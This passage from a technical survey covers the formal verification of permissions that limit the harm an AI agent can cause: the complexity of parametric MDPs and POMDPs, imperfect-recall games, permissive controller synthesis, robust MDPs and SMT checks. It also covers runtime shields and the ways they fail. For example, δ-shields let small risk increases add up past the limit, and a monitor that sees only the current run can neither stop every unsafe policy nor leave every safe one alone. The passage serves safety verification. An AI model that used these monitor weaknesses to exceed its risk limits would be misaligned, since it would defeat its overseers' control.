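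The model must use the same unknown probability in several places. An interval Markov chain instead lets each transition probability vary separately within a range. For the absent-minded driver, this would allow an exit probability of 0 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which earns 4, even though the driver cannot tell the exits apart. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, similarly reject interval models as often too pessimistic, because if the intervals represent uncertainty about a coin, the coin could behave differently depending on an agent's memory.

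### Solving for the unknowns is ∃R-complete

The chain's threshold question is in ∃R because an existential formula over the real numbers can express it. The formula's variables are the policy's probabilities and the probability of reaching the target from each state. Its equations are those of an ordinary Markov chain, except that they contain products of unknowns.

As in any Markov chain, the formula must also identify the states that cannot reach the target. Which states these are depends on the policy, because setting an unknown to 0 removes transitions. Junges and colleagues therefore give every state a rank. A state counts as connected to the target only if it has a possible transition to a connected state of lower rank, and the formula sets the probability of reaching the target to 0 for all other states.

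A small example shows why the problem is also hard for ∃R. Chance picks one of three tests with equal probability, and the agent then chooses left or right one or more times. It causes harm in the first test if it chooses left four times in a row, in the second if it chooses left and then right, and in the third if it chooses right at once. All the decisions look alike, and the agent chooses left with probability x each time. The probability of harm is

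h(x) = (x⁴ + x(1 − x) + (1 − x))/3 = 1/4 + (x² − 1/2)²/3.

Both deterministic policies cause harm with probability 1/3. A policy that chooses left with probability x keeps the probability of harm to at most 1/4 only if x² = 1/2, so the only successful policy has x = 1/√2. Choosing left with probability 0.7 gives a harm probability of about 0.25003, slightly above the limit.

The threshold question in this example amounts to whether an equation has a solution between 0 and 1. Junges and colleagues extend this to any system of quadratic equations. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃R-hard even when every unknown must lie between 0 and 1. If f is the sum of the squares of the equations' left-hand sides, the system has a solution exactly when f can be 0. The next step is to build a chain whose probability of reaching the target rises and falls with f.

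1. Negative terms cannot be probabilities, so the reduction rewrites them. For instance, −xy = (1 − x)y + (1 − y) − 1. Longer products work in the same way. All remaining negative numbers are then constants.
2. Adding a large enough constant A removes the negative constants, and dividing by a large enough B brings the sum of all the coefficients below 1.
3. The chain starts by choosing one term of the result at random, with the term's coefficient as its probability. It then goes through the factors of the term one at a time. A factor x lets it continue with probability x, and a factor 1 − x with probability 1 − x. If it passes every factor, it reaches the target, and otherwise it stops elsewhere.

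The chain reaches the target with probability (f + A)/B, so f can be 0 if and only if this probability can be at most A/B. Their worked example is the polynomial y − 2x²y, which becomes

2(1 − x)xy + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − y) + y − 2.

With A = 2 and B = 8, four branches with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8 represent it. The three tests above come from the equation 2x² − 1 = 0, with A = 3 and B = 12.

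The construction adapts an earlier one by Ventsislav Chonev and takes polynomial time. Junges and colleagues conclude that the question is ∃R-complete for both "at most" and "at least" thresholds, even when the chain has no loops, so it is hard even over short horizons. It is still hard if every unknown must be strictly between 0 and 1, which practical tools often require to keep all the model's transitions possible.

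### A fixed number of unknowns

If the number of unknowns is fixed, the question is in P. The main step, from earlier work by Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein, is to solve the chain's linear equations while leaving the unknowns as symbols. This gives a single ratio of two polynomials, like h(p) in the hidden-risk example, however many states the chain has. The threshold then becomes a condition on a fixed number of real variables, which an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. The running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so eliminating the thousands that stand for states helps greatly.

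A blind policy with k actions has only k − 1 unknowns, so the question is in P for any fixed k. A blind agent with three actions is therefore easy to check in theory, even in a very large explicit model. Both hardness proofs by Vlassis and colleagues rely on the number of unknowns growing with the model. The controller with five memory states has 1,400 unknowns, and the fixed-k argument does not make it easy to check. A later section covers the solvers used for such systems.

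Parametric models can also include choices that the agent does not control. In a version of rock-paper-scissors by Junges and colleagues, the unknowns are the player's probabilities, which must meet the threshold whatever moves the opponent chooses. Deciding whether such probabilities exist in such models is in NP for a fixed number of unknowns and ∃R-complete in general. The exact complexity for a fixed number is open, even with one unknown.

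### Strict thresholds

The proof of ∃R-completeness for chains does not cover strict thresholds, which ask whether the probability can be strictly more than θ. Refuting a guarantee that the probability is at most θ means answering this question. If some policy exceeds a strict threshold, so does one with rational probabilities, because a small enough rounding keeps the value above θ. An equation such as x² = 1/2, which has only irrational solutions, therefore cannot be encoded directly.

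Junges and colleagues proved that checking strict thresholds is NP-hard, using a chain built from a 3SAT formula. The unknowns represent the values of the variables. The agent first gives every variable's value twice, and the run ends if the two answers differ. In each later round, the chain either stops at the target or draws a random clause, and the agent must pick a literal from that clause and confirm its value. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy reaches the target with probability 1. If not, every policy has a clause in which each confirmation fails at least half the time. In any round, the chain is at most twice as likely to stop at the target as to fail at this clause, so the agent succeeds with probability at most 2/3. An algorithm that always estimated the highest success probability to within 0.1 could therefore decide satisfiability.

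They left open whether strict thresholds are also ∃R-complete. In the same year, Gimbert and colleagues announced that they are, for one-player games whose payoffs are polynomials in the player's probabilities. Their proof converts a non-strict threshold into a strict one by adding a tiny bonus δ to the payoff. Because δ is too small to write down, the game includes an extra unknown y₀ and a penalty meant to hold y₀ at δ. However, the penalty is too weak. Raising y₀ by 1/2 adds 1/2 to the payoff, while the penalty subtracts only 1/4, so the player can gain far more than δ, and the answer may change from no to yes.

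The theorem is nevertheless correct, and a short argument also closes the gap for chains. Junges and colleagues show that it is ∃R-hard to decide whether polynomials g₁, …, gₘ can all be negative at once when their variables lie between 0 and 1. They use this result for models with an opponent, who can pick whichever polynomial is worst for the agent. But a single strict inequality can express the same condition without an opponent. The polynomials can all be negative if and only if some values of their variables, together with further unknowns y₁, …, yₘ and t between 0 and 1, satisfy

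t² > Σᵢ (t + yᵢ²gᵢ)².

If the inequality holds, t is positive and every term t + yᵢ²gᵢ is smaller than t in absolute value, so every gᵢ is negative. Conversely, if every gᵢ is negative, choosing a small positive t and setting yᵢ² = t/(−gᵢ) makes every term on the right 0, so the inequality holds. The chain construction turns this inequality into a strict threshold on a probability. The strict questions are therefore also ∃R-complete for chains and one-player games.

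The rational solutions to a strict threshold may still be too long to write down. A list of inequalities can require each unknown to be smaller than the square of the one before it. If the first unknown must be below 1/2, then after 40 squarings the last one must be below 2 to the power −2⁴⁰. Its binary expansion begins with about a trillion zeros, although the list fits on one page.

### Games with imperfect recall

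Game theorists study similar questions under the name "imperfect recall". In a one-player game with imperfect recall, the player's choices and chance events determine a path through a tree. The tree's decision points are grouped into information sets, and the player cannot distinguish points in the same set. An information set corresponds to an observation in a POMDP. The player is absent-minded if a path can pass through the same information set twice.

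Gimbert and colleagues show that every polynomial is the expected payoff of such a game. In the game for 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1, chance picks one of the four terms, each with probability 1/4. The player then makes one decision for each factor in the term. If the player takes the required action every time, the payoff is four times the term's coefficient (12, 20, −32 or −4). Payoffs can be negative, so this construction does not need the rewriting step used for chains. Deciding whether the player can achieve an expected payoff of at least 0 is ∃R-complete. Without absent-mindedness the problem is NP-complete, since no variable then appears squared and some deterministic policy is optimal.

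The construction also shows that the threshold question for blind policies is ∃R-complete when the number of actions is part of the input. Given a system of quadratic equations with unknowns x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1, the agent has two actions, aᵢ and bᵢ, for each unknown. The total penalty is the sum of the squared equations and a term (π(aᵢ) + π(bᵢ) − 1/n)² for each i. A policy that makes these extra terms zero gives aᵢ and bᵢ a combined probability of 1/n, so nπ(aᵢ) can take any value from 0 to 1 and represent xᵢ. The total penalty is a polynomial in π, and it can be the expected penalty in a game where all decisions look alike to the agent.

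Some forgetful agents are still easy to analyse because what they forget does not matter. Gimbert and colleagues look for an unknown x that splits the payoff into x·f₀ + (1 − x)·f₁ + f₂, where the three parts share no other unknowns. If they can keep splitting each part this way, the game is equivalent to one in which the agent forgets nothing. They can check whether this works and find the best payoff in polynomial time. In 3xy + 2(1 − x)z, for example, the agent can choose y and z separately, then choose x by comparing 3 with 2.

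Playing optimally against an opponent can require irrational probabilities even if nobody is absent-minded. In one game, the player chooses between two options twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. An opponent who has seen neither choice then picks one of two options. If all three choices are "first", the player earns 2, and if all are "second", the player earns 1. Otherwise, the player earns 0. The player maximises the guaranteed expected payoff by choosing the first option with probability √2 − 1 both times, which gives 2(3 − 2√2), or about 0.343. Larger games of this type can encode sums of square roots.

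### How much approximation helps

Tewolde and colleagues study a version of the threshold question in which an algorithm may also answer yes if the best payoff falls short of the threshold by at most a tiny amount ε. This version is in NP even when ε is exponentially small, because a policy with a polynomial number of digits can serve as a certificate. In finite games, the extra difficulty of ∃R over NP therefore matters only if the comparison with the threshold must be exact. For example, a checker who can accept a harm probability of 0.25003 instead of 0.25 can use a decimal approximation of 1/√2 rather than its exact value.

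Even approximation is hard, because no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme exists unless NP = ZPP, where ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in expected polynomial time. The error ε is measured as a fraction of the range between the worst and best payoffs. The result holds even for games with three levels and a single information set, in which the player is effectively blind. It does not rule out algorithms that are efficient for each fixed ε but slow down sharply as ε shrinks. For chains with loops, the 3SAT chain shows that polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee even a fixed error of 0.1 unless P = NP.

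Another option is to settle for a policy that no small change can improve. Tewolde and colleagues show that one notion of equilibrium for forgetful agents corresponds to the points where gradient methods can stop. Finding such a point approximately is complete for CLS, a class of problems in which steady local improvement always leads to a solution but may need many steps. An equilibrium can still have a much lower payoff than the best policy. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. It earns 1 for choosing left both times, 0.9 for choosing right both times, and 0 otherwise. If it chooses left with probability x, its expected payoff is x² + 0.9(1 − x)². A gradient method that starts at x = 0.4 moves to x = 0 and stops there with a payoff of 0.9, so it misses the policies near x = 1 that meet a threshold of 0.95.

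### The shape of the achievable values

Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, give a geometric explanation for such dead ends. They treat the expected payoffs from all starting states as the coordinates of a point and ask which points memoryless randomised policies can reach. Dadashi and colleagues had shown that, with full observation, these points form a shape with flat sides. Changing the policy in one state moves the point along a straight line.

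With partial observation, the boundaries can be curved. Let V₁ be the absent-minded driver's expected payoff from the first exit and V₂ the expected payoff from the second. Then V₂ = 1 + 3e and V₁ = (1 − e)V₂, so every achievable pair lies on the parabola

V₁ = V₂(4 − V₂)/3, with V₂ between 1 and 4.

A driver who could tell the exits apart could achieve every pair in a four-sided region with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (4, 4) and (0, 4). The corner (4, 4) is best from both starting points. On the parabola, V₁ is highest when V₂ = 2, but V₂ reaches its maximum of 4 when V₁ = 0.

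The best policy under partial observation therefore depends on where the process is likely to start. If the driver starts at either exit with equal probability, the best e rises from 1/3 to 5/6. Anderson and Montúfar find the same effect in other POMDPs, whereas the best policy in an MDP is the same for all starting distributions.

Their main theorem describes the achievable points with a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities. The proof also shows that the problem is easy when the payoff from every state is given. The policy's probabilities then appear only linearly in the remaining equations, so a linear program can decide whether some memoryless policy produces exactly those payoffs. A threshold question is harder because it gives only one bound on an average of these payoffs, so the payoffs themselves must also be found.

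They also generated random POMDPs and ran a gradient method on each from 50 random starting policies. The runs ended at almost the same payoff with full observation, but at noticeably different payoffs with partial observation, where runs with different local optima became more common as the number of states grew. Giving the agent some memory of past observations reduced the spread in payoffs but did not remove it. A run that ends above the threshold proves that a good enough policy exists, but 50 runs that end below it do not prove that there is none.

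## Guarantees over every policy a permission allows

Proving that a permission is safe requires a bound on the harm of the worst policy it allows. Fifty searches that find no harmful policy do not provide that bound. If Π is the set of allowed policies and h(π) is the harm of policy π, the guarantee "h(π) ≤ θ for every π in Π" holds exactly when the supremum (least upper bound) of h over Π is at most θ. The difficulty of computing this supremum depends on what the permission restricts. The table covers four kinds of permission in an explicit model.

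| What the permission does | How to find the worst allowed policy | Complexity of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids some actions in some states | Solve a smaller MDP | Polynomial |
| Caps the probability of an action in a state | Solve a linear program over visit frequencies | Polynomial |
| Sets a budget for the expected cost | Solve a constrained MDP | Polynomial for randomised policies, coNP-complete for deterministic memoryless ones |
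| Requires one randomised rule for all states that look alike | Solve a system of polynomial inequalities | ∀R-complete |

### Forbidden actions

Deleting the forbidden actions from the transition table leaves a smaller MDP whose policies are exactly the allowed ones. Finding the worst allowed policy means maximising harm in this MDP, which linear programming can do in polynomial time. Some deterministic memoryless policy causes at least as much harm as any other allowed policy, so the worst-case bound also covers agents that randomise or use memory.

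In the example where 20% of tasks are risky, we now assume the agent can see which ones. If the permission allows every action, the worst policy always acts directly and causes harm with probability 0.1. If the permission forbids "direct" on risky tasks, the worst policy acts directly only on routine tasks, and the probability of harm falls to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The same method works when an opponent also makes choices in the model. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, study a robot whose path a second robot may block. Finding one good policy against such an opponent means solving a two-player game, which is in both NP and coNP but has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Checking a permission is easier because the guarantee must hold for every allowed action and every move of the opponent. A single adversary can therefore make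 both kinds of choice, which turns the game back into an MDP.

Guarantees about payoffs need an extra check, because a permission that allows an action such as "wait" in every state also allows an agent to wait forever and never finish its task.

### Caps on the probability of an action

A permission may allow a risky action only some of the time, for example by requiring that the agent choose action a in state s with probability at most c(s, a). Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent picks a in s before the run ends. The agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, so

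Σ_a y(s, a) = [1 if s is the starting state] + Σ_{s′, a} P(s | s′, a) · y(s′, a).

The agent picks a in a fraction y(s, a)/Σ_b y(s, b) of its visits to s. Multiplying by the number of visits turns the cap into a linear inequality:

y(s, a) ≤ c(s, a) · Σ_b y(s, b).

The probability of harm is also linear in y, since it is the sum over s and a of y(s, a) times the probability that a leads from s directly to a bad state. Maximising it under these constraints is therefore a linear program.

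In the original direct/review example, let y_d and y_r be the expected numbers of direct actions and reviews. They satisfy y_d + y_r = 1 + 0.4y_r, and the probability of harm is 0.1y_d. With a cap of 0.375 on "direct", the linear program maximises 0.1y_d subject to y_d ≤ 0.375(y_d + y_r). The solution is y_d = 0.5 and y_r ≈ 0.83, so the worst allowed policy causes harm with probability 0.05. This matches the earlier bound from the formula for h, but the linear program also works in models where harm is not an increasing function of a single probability.

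The bound also holds for agents with memory, because an agent that varies its probabilities from visit to visit but never exceeds the cap satisfies the same inequalities.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, use a program of this form for a different purpose. In their model, an adversarial environment picks each transition distribution from a set described by linear inequalities. They prove that the environment's best strategy needs no memory and can be found in polynomial time. The model also covers a capped agent, because linear inequalities describe the mixtures of actions that respect the cap. Their method handles runs that never end by first setting aside the states where harm is impossible and those where the environment can make it certain.

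### Cost budgets

A budget limits the total expected cost of the agent's actions. If action a costs k(s, a) in state s, the permission requires

Σ_{s, a} k(s, a) · y(s, a) ≤ B.

An MDP with such a requirement is called a constrained MDP. The budget adds a single linear inequality to the program, so the guarantee remains easy to check if the agent may randomise. Unlike a cap, the budget links the agent's choices in different states, because using less of it in one state leaves more for another.

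For deterministic policies, this makes the problem hard. Suppose the environment sends one of three requests with equal probability, and the agent either carries it out or refuses it at no cost and no risk. The requests cost 4, 3 and 3 and cause harm with probability 0.09, 0.06 and 0.06. The expected cost may be at most 2, so the requests that a deterministic agent carries out may cost at most 6 in total. The worst such agent carries out the two requests that cost 3 and causes harm with probability 0.12/3 = 0.04. A randomised agent can raise this probability to 0.13/3, or about 0.0433, by always carrying out the first request and carrying out one of the others two times out of three when it arrives. A limit of 0.042 on the probability of harm therefore holds for every deterministic agent but not for every randomised one.

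With n requests, the deterministic agent faces the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with the greatest total value while keeping their total weight within a limit. Deciding whether a given value is achievable is NP-complete, so deciding whether some deterministic policy exceeds a harm limit is NP-hard, and checking the guarantee that none does is coNP-hard. For memoryless policies, this check is also in coNP, because a single policy that exceeds the limit is a short, easily checked refutation. The randomised agent may take fractions of items, so it can maximise harm by taking requests in order of harm per unit of cost, starting with the highest. The most harm it can cause is also an upper bound for deterministic agents. In the example, the linear program proves that a limit of 0.045 holds for both.

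An expected budget does not limit the cost of any single run. The agent in the example has an average budget of 2 but sometimes spends 4. To enforce a hard limit, one can add the remaining budget to the state and forbid any action whose cost exceeds it. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is B, this multiplies the number of states by up to B + 1, so a budget of a million can require about a million copies of every state.

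Expected values can also be used to check guarantees that compare the probabilities of two outcomes. John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin is to toss it twice, use the first toss if the two differ, and start again otherwise. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, apply this method to a coin whose probability of landing on one side can change from toss to toss between 0.59 and 0.61. They treat the choice of bias as a policy and give a reward of 1 for one outcome and −1 for the other. The smallest and largest expected rewards bound the difference between the two probabilities. Their program confirmed that the probabilities can differ, but never by more than 0.1. The difference is largest, about 0.042 (0.02/0.4802), when the policy uses 0.61 for the first toss of each pair and 0.59 for the second.

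### One rule for states that look alike

The fourth kind of permission lets the agent choose any probabilities it likes, but requires the same ones in all states that share an observation. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, represent such a set of policies as a parametric Markov chain. The visit frequencies no longer give a linear program. Requiring equal probabilities in states s and s′ means that

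y(s, a) · Σ_b y(s′, b) = y(s′, a) · Σ_b y(s, b),

which multiplies unknowns by each other.

The guarantee now requires a polynomial inequality to hold for all permitted values of the unknowns, so checking it is in ∀R, the complement of ∃R. The guarantee fails if some permitted policy has harm strictly above θ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is ∃R-complete by the argument in the previous section, so checking the guarantee is ∀R-complete. With a fixed number of unknowns, the problem is still in P. If the agent may also remember its whole history, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the guarantee holds.

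### Assuming a fully informed agent

A checker can avoid these difficulties by assuming that the agent sees the whole state, much as Khaled and colleagues let their maze robot know its coordinates. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP and can only add to the set of allowed policies. If every policy in the larger set stays within the limit, so does every policy that the permission really allows. A violation may be a false alarm, because the policy that breaks the limit may not be one that the permission really allows.

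The shortcut sometimes gives the exact worst case. Suppose the agent in the hidden-risk example cannot tell risky tasks from routine ones and may choose "direct" with probability at most 0.24. An informed agent could use different probabilities for the two kinds of task, but harm increases with the probability of "direct" on both, so its most harmful choice is 0.24 for each, which the uninformed agent can also make. The linear program therefore gives the true worst case, about 0.049, which proves that the permission meets a limit of 0.05.

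In the absent-minded driver example, if payoff measures damage, a forgetful driver can cause at most 4/3, while one who can tell the exits apart can cause 4. A limit of 2 therefore holds for the forgetful driver, but the shortcut fails to prove it. The gap can be much larger. Suppose an agent makes twenty choices that all look alike to it and causes harm only if it picks a ten times and then b ten times. An informed agent can do this with certainty, but a blind policy succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

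If the check fails, the next step is to examine the informed agent's worst policy. If that policy treats look-alike states alike, the permission allows it and the failure is real. Otherwise the checker can split the range of the shared probability and test each part separately. An informed driver who must exit with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4 at both exits causes damage of at most 0.7 × 2.2 = 1.54, and no other interval of width 0.1 allows more. Ten easy checks therefore prove that the damage stays within the limit of 2. Intervals of width 0.01 lower the bound to about 1.35, close to the true maximum of 4/3. But the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Ten unknowns with ten intervals each give ten billion combinations.

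The shortcut of treating the agent as fully informed also helps when nobody knows how much the agent remembers. Memory does not help a fully informed agent maximise the probability of harm, so if the check passes, the result holds for agents with any amount of memory. The check can therefore settle some cases of a problem that is undecidable in general.

### Finding the most permissive set of rules

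Someone who writes a permission usually wants to allow as much as possible within the limit. Dräger and colleagues call this problem permissive controller synthesis. They call a permission a multi-strategy, which gives a set of allowed actions for each state. Each banned action incurs a penalty, and the aim is to find a multi-strategy that keeps the total penalty small while ensuring that every allowed policy meets the requirement.

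In the robot example, the robot must reach the target in at most five moves on average. The best policy needs 3.5 moves, and an alternative route needs exactly five. The most permissive solution therefore allows both routes and bans only one action, moving north at one location. With a limit of 16 moves, no ban is needed.

A multi-strategy may also be random. In the direct/review example, before each step a controller could offer only "review" with probability 0.625 and both actions with probability 0.375. The agent then cannot choose "direct" with probability above 0.375, so the controller enforces the earlier cap without knowing the agent's own probabilities. If banning "direct" has a penalty of 1, this permission has an expected penalty of 0.625, compared with 1 for a permanent ban.

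These are static penalties, which count each state once. Dynamic penalties count a ban each time the agent encounters it and take the worst case over allowed policies. An agent that always reviews makes 1.67 choices on average, so the dynamic penalties are about 1.04 for the random ban and 1.67 for the permanent one.

With random bans and static penalties, there may be no best solution. Dräger and colleagues give an example in which the agent must eventually "go" but could "stay" for ever. If the controller bans "stay" with probability ε at every step, the agent must eventually go. Every positive ε works, and a smaller one always has a smaller penalty, but ε = 0 fails.

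Checking a given multi-strategy takes polynomial time, but Dräger and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists with a penalty of at most c is NP-complete for deterministic multi-strategies. Their hardness proof is based on the knapsack problem. For randomised multi-strategies, the problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. They also reduce comparing sums of square roots to the randomised version, so a much better upper bound would settle a long-open problem.

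For deterministic multi-strategies, they propose mixed-integer linear programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The variable y_{s,a} is 1 if the permission allows action a in state s and 0 if it does not, while x_s is a lower bound on the agent's expected total reward from s. The main constraint is

x_s ≤ Σ_t P(t | s, a) · x_t + R(s, a) + (1 − y_{s,a}).

If the permission allows a, the last term is zero, and x_s cannot exceed what the agent would get after choosing a. If it bans a, the extra 1 makes the constraint irrelevant, because the rewards are scaled so that every expected total is below 1. Further variables handle loops in which the agent earns nothing. The solver produces a series of permissions, each valid and more permissive than the last, so a user can stop early and keep the latest one.

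Randomised multi-strategies would require multiplying unknowns together, which this method cannot do. Dräger and colleagues therefore allow only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, such as tenths, and translate the problem into a larger deterministic one. They also prove that the controller never needs to randomise between more than two sets of actions in any state, which reduces the search.

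### Shielding

A shield enforces a permission while the agent runs. Based on the history and the agent's next choice, it either allows that choice or replaces it with a safer one. A classical shield permits only actions that keep the probability of harm as low as possible. If the allowed probability of harm is zero, the shield blocks every unsafe policy and never interferes with a safe one.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the limit on the probability of harm is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce it without interfering with safe policies. In the counterexample, the environment moves the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a risky one that always causes harm. With a limit of 0.5, the agent may take the risky action in either state but not in both. When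 a run reaches the first state and the agent chooses the risky action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the risky action only in the first state. If it allows the action, it must block the risky action in runs that reach the second state, which interferes with the safe policy that takes it only there.

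The same reasoning applies to expected-cost budgets. If each risky action costs 1 and the budget is 0.5, a monitor that sees only the current run must either let some agents exceed the budget or block some that would have stayed within it. Someone with access to the whole policy can avoid both errors by computing its expected cost in advance.

Several kinds of shield give a weaker guarantee. *δ-shields*, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested on the arcade game Pac-Man, block an action if it raises the lowest achievable probability of harm by more than a fixed factor. Heck and colleagues show that many small increases can still add up. In their example, an agent passes through three stages. It can accept or avoid a 10% risk in each of the first two, and the third always carries a 10% risk. Accepting a risk raises the lowest achievable probability of harm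 from 0.1 to 0.19, so a shield that allows increases of up to a factor of two permits it both times. If the agent accepts both risks, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which would exceed a limit of 0.2.

Heck and colleagues propose two alternatives that track the risk so far. Suppose the agent in this example tosses a fair coin to decide whether to accept the first risk.

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from then on and in all other runs. Harm would then have probability 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the shield allows the coin toss. It never blocks a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through.
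- A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent will be as reckless as possible. Harm would then have probability 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, so the shield blocks the coin toss. It always respects the limit but may block safe policies.

Saturated shields lie between these. They respect the limit, but allowing any further policy would break it. In the two-state example, one such shield allows the risky action with probability up to 0.3 in the first state and up to 0.7 in the second. Any other two caps that add up to 1 would also work, so there are infinitely many saturated shields and no single best one. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield but give no general algorithm for computing one.

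Their practical method starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of the agent's past choices, adding each one to the permission if the worst allowed policy would still meet the limit. The order matters because an early addition may use up risk allowance that a later, more useful one needs. The shield can also update itself during use, but only between runs. In the two-state example, a shield that updated itself mid-run could approve the risky action in whichever of the two states the run reached. Each approval would look safe on its own, but the agent would cause harm in every run.

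The shields were tested on agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. The table shows results for a drone delivery task with a limit of 0.2 and a power management task with a limit of 0.05.

| Shield | Drone: harm | Drone: choices allowed | Power: harm | Power: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 | 21% | 0 | 77% |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
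| Learned during use | 0.160 | 54% | 0.047 | 84% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% | 0.050 | 85% |
| Built from a log, memoryless | 0.054 | 24% | 0.044 | 84% |

In both tasks the δ-shield never intervened, and the agents exceeded the risk limit. The shields built from a log used almost all the permitted risk. Memory made a large difference for the drone but hardly any for power management. The δ-shield did better on a larger drone task with about 87,000 states. It allowed 92% of choices and kept harm at 0.139, compared with 74% and 0.200 for the shield built from a log. However, the δ-shield had no advance guarantee that harm would stay below the limit of 0.2.

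The shields that learned during use handled at least 700 choices per second on one processor core, and no shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. Most shields built from a log came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a different shield while the agent is still learning, with harm limits from 0.001 to 0.05 and up to 100,000 states.

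### When the environment is uncertain too

All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are correct. A robust MDP instead specifies a set of possible transition tables, and the guarantee must hold for each of them. The set is called (s, a)-rectangular if the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of the rest. For example, a set defined by giving each probability its own interval is (s, a)-rectangular.

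Suppose that in the original direct/review example, acting directly causes harm with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and a review is inconclusive with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The worst-case harm probability is then 0.12p/(0.5 + 0.5p). The cap of 0.375 on "direct" now allows a harm probability of about 0.065, and keeping it to 0.05 requires lowering the cap to about 0.263.

Checking a permission based on bans or caps still takes polynomial time under (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set. The guarantee covers every allowed policy and every possible environment, so a single adversary can choose both, and the program of Asadi and colleagues applies again. Finding a policy that works in every possible environment is harder, because the agent and the environment then have opposing aims. Suilen and Pérez (2026) study this problem for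 discounted rewards in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*.

- For a given memoryless policy, finding its worst-case payoff takes polynomial time under (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty.
- Deciding whether some policy's worst-case payoff reaches a threshold is in NP under the same assumption. If the discount factor is fixed, policy iteration solves the problem in polynomial time.
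- If the uncertainty about different actions in the same state may be linked, the best policy may need to randomise, and the problem is in PSPACE.

Suilen and Pérez also show that a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold question would yield one for parity games, a class of infinite two-player games. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open problem.

Asadi and colleagues cover requirements such as reaching a goal or repeatedly providing a service. They prove that a fixed memoryless policy can be evaluated exactly in polynomial time, and they use policy iteration to find the best one. Policy iteration scaled much better than translating the problem into an explicit game on two of their three benchmarks. The explicit game was faster on the third, where each action has few possible outcomes.

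Checking even one policy becomes difficult if the same unknown affects several states, as when one sensor with an unknown error rate is used throughout. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct, for any polynomial in such unknowns, a model in which a fixed policy's payoff equals that polynomial. Deciding whether the payoff stays at or below 0 in every possible environment is therefore ∀R-hard. As with look-alike states, the difficulty comes from using one unknown number in several places, and a similar shortcut is to treat each occurrence as a separate unknown. This makes the uncertainty rectangular and the check easy, and a policy that passes is still guaranteed to meet the threshold in the original model.

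Engelen and colleagues focus mainly on regret, the difference between a policy's payoff and the best payoff achievable in the same environment. One of their examples is a machine with an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1. It succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)², where the calibration setting c can be any multiple of 1/8. A single setting of 1/2 has a regret of up to 1/4. Preparing three settings (0, 1/2 and 1) and using the best one for the actual slip level reduces the maximum regret to 1/16, and five evenly spaced settings reduce it to 1/64.

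Checking a limit on regret is harder than checking a limit on harm because it requires comparing two policies in the same environment. Even under (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty, checking a regret limit is coNP-hard for a single policy and ∀R-complete for a set of prepared policies. In one small model with a single unknown x, two policies' payoffs differ by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This difference is zero at both ends of the range and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, so checking only the extreme environments would show no difference.

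## SMT solvers applied to threshold questions

A guarantee holds if no allowed policy breaks the limit, so one way to check it is to describe a violation as a logical formula and search for a solution. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers take a formula about numbers or other data and try either to find values that make it true or to prove that none exist.

For the direct/review example with a limit of 0.05, a violation is a solution to

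h = 0.1p + 0.4(1 − p)h, 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, h > 0.05.

This formula is satisfiable, for example by p = 0.5 and h = 0.0625, which give a violating policy and its probability of harm. Adding the cap p ≤ 0.375 makes the formula unsatisfiable, because the equation and h > 0.05 together imply p > 0.375. This proves the guarantee for every blind policy within the cap. To ask the existence question, we would replace h > 0.05 with h ≤ 0.05, and any solution would be a policy that meets the limit.

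### How the solver searches

Permissions often combine true/false conditions with numerical limits. Suppose the agent may act directly with probability p of at most 0.2 in normal mode and at most 0.5 in urgent mode. The formula then includes a true/false variable u for urgent mode and two more conditions, "if not u, then p ≤ 0.2" and "if u, then p ≤ 0.5".

An SMT solver splits the work between two programs. A SAT solver treats each numerical condition as a yes/no statement and looks for truth values that fit the formula's logical structure. A theory solver for real arithmetic then checks whether any numbers give the conditions those truth values.

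1. The SAT solver sets u to false, which requires p ≤ 0.2.
2. The theory solver finds that h is then below 0.03, so p ≤ 0.2, the equation and h > 0.05 cannot all hold.
3. The SAT solver adds this conflict to the formula as a new clause. Since the equation and h > 0.05 are compulsory, p ≤ 0.2 must be false, so u must be true.
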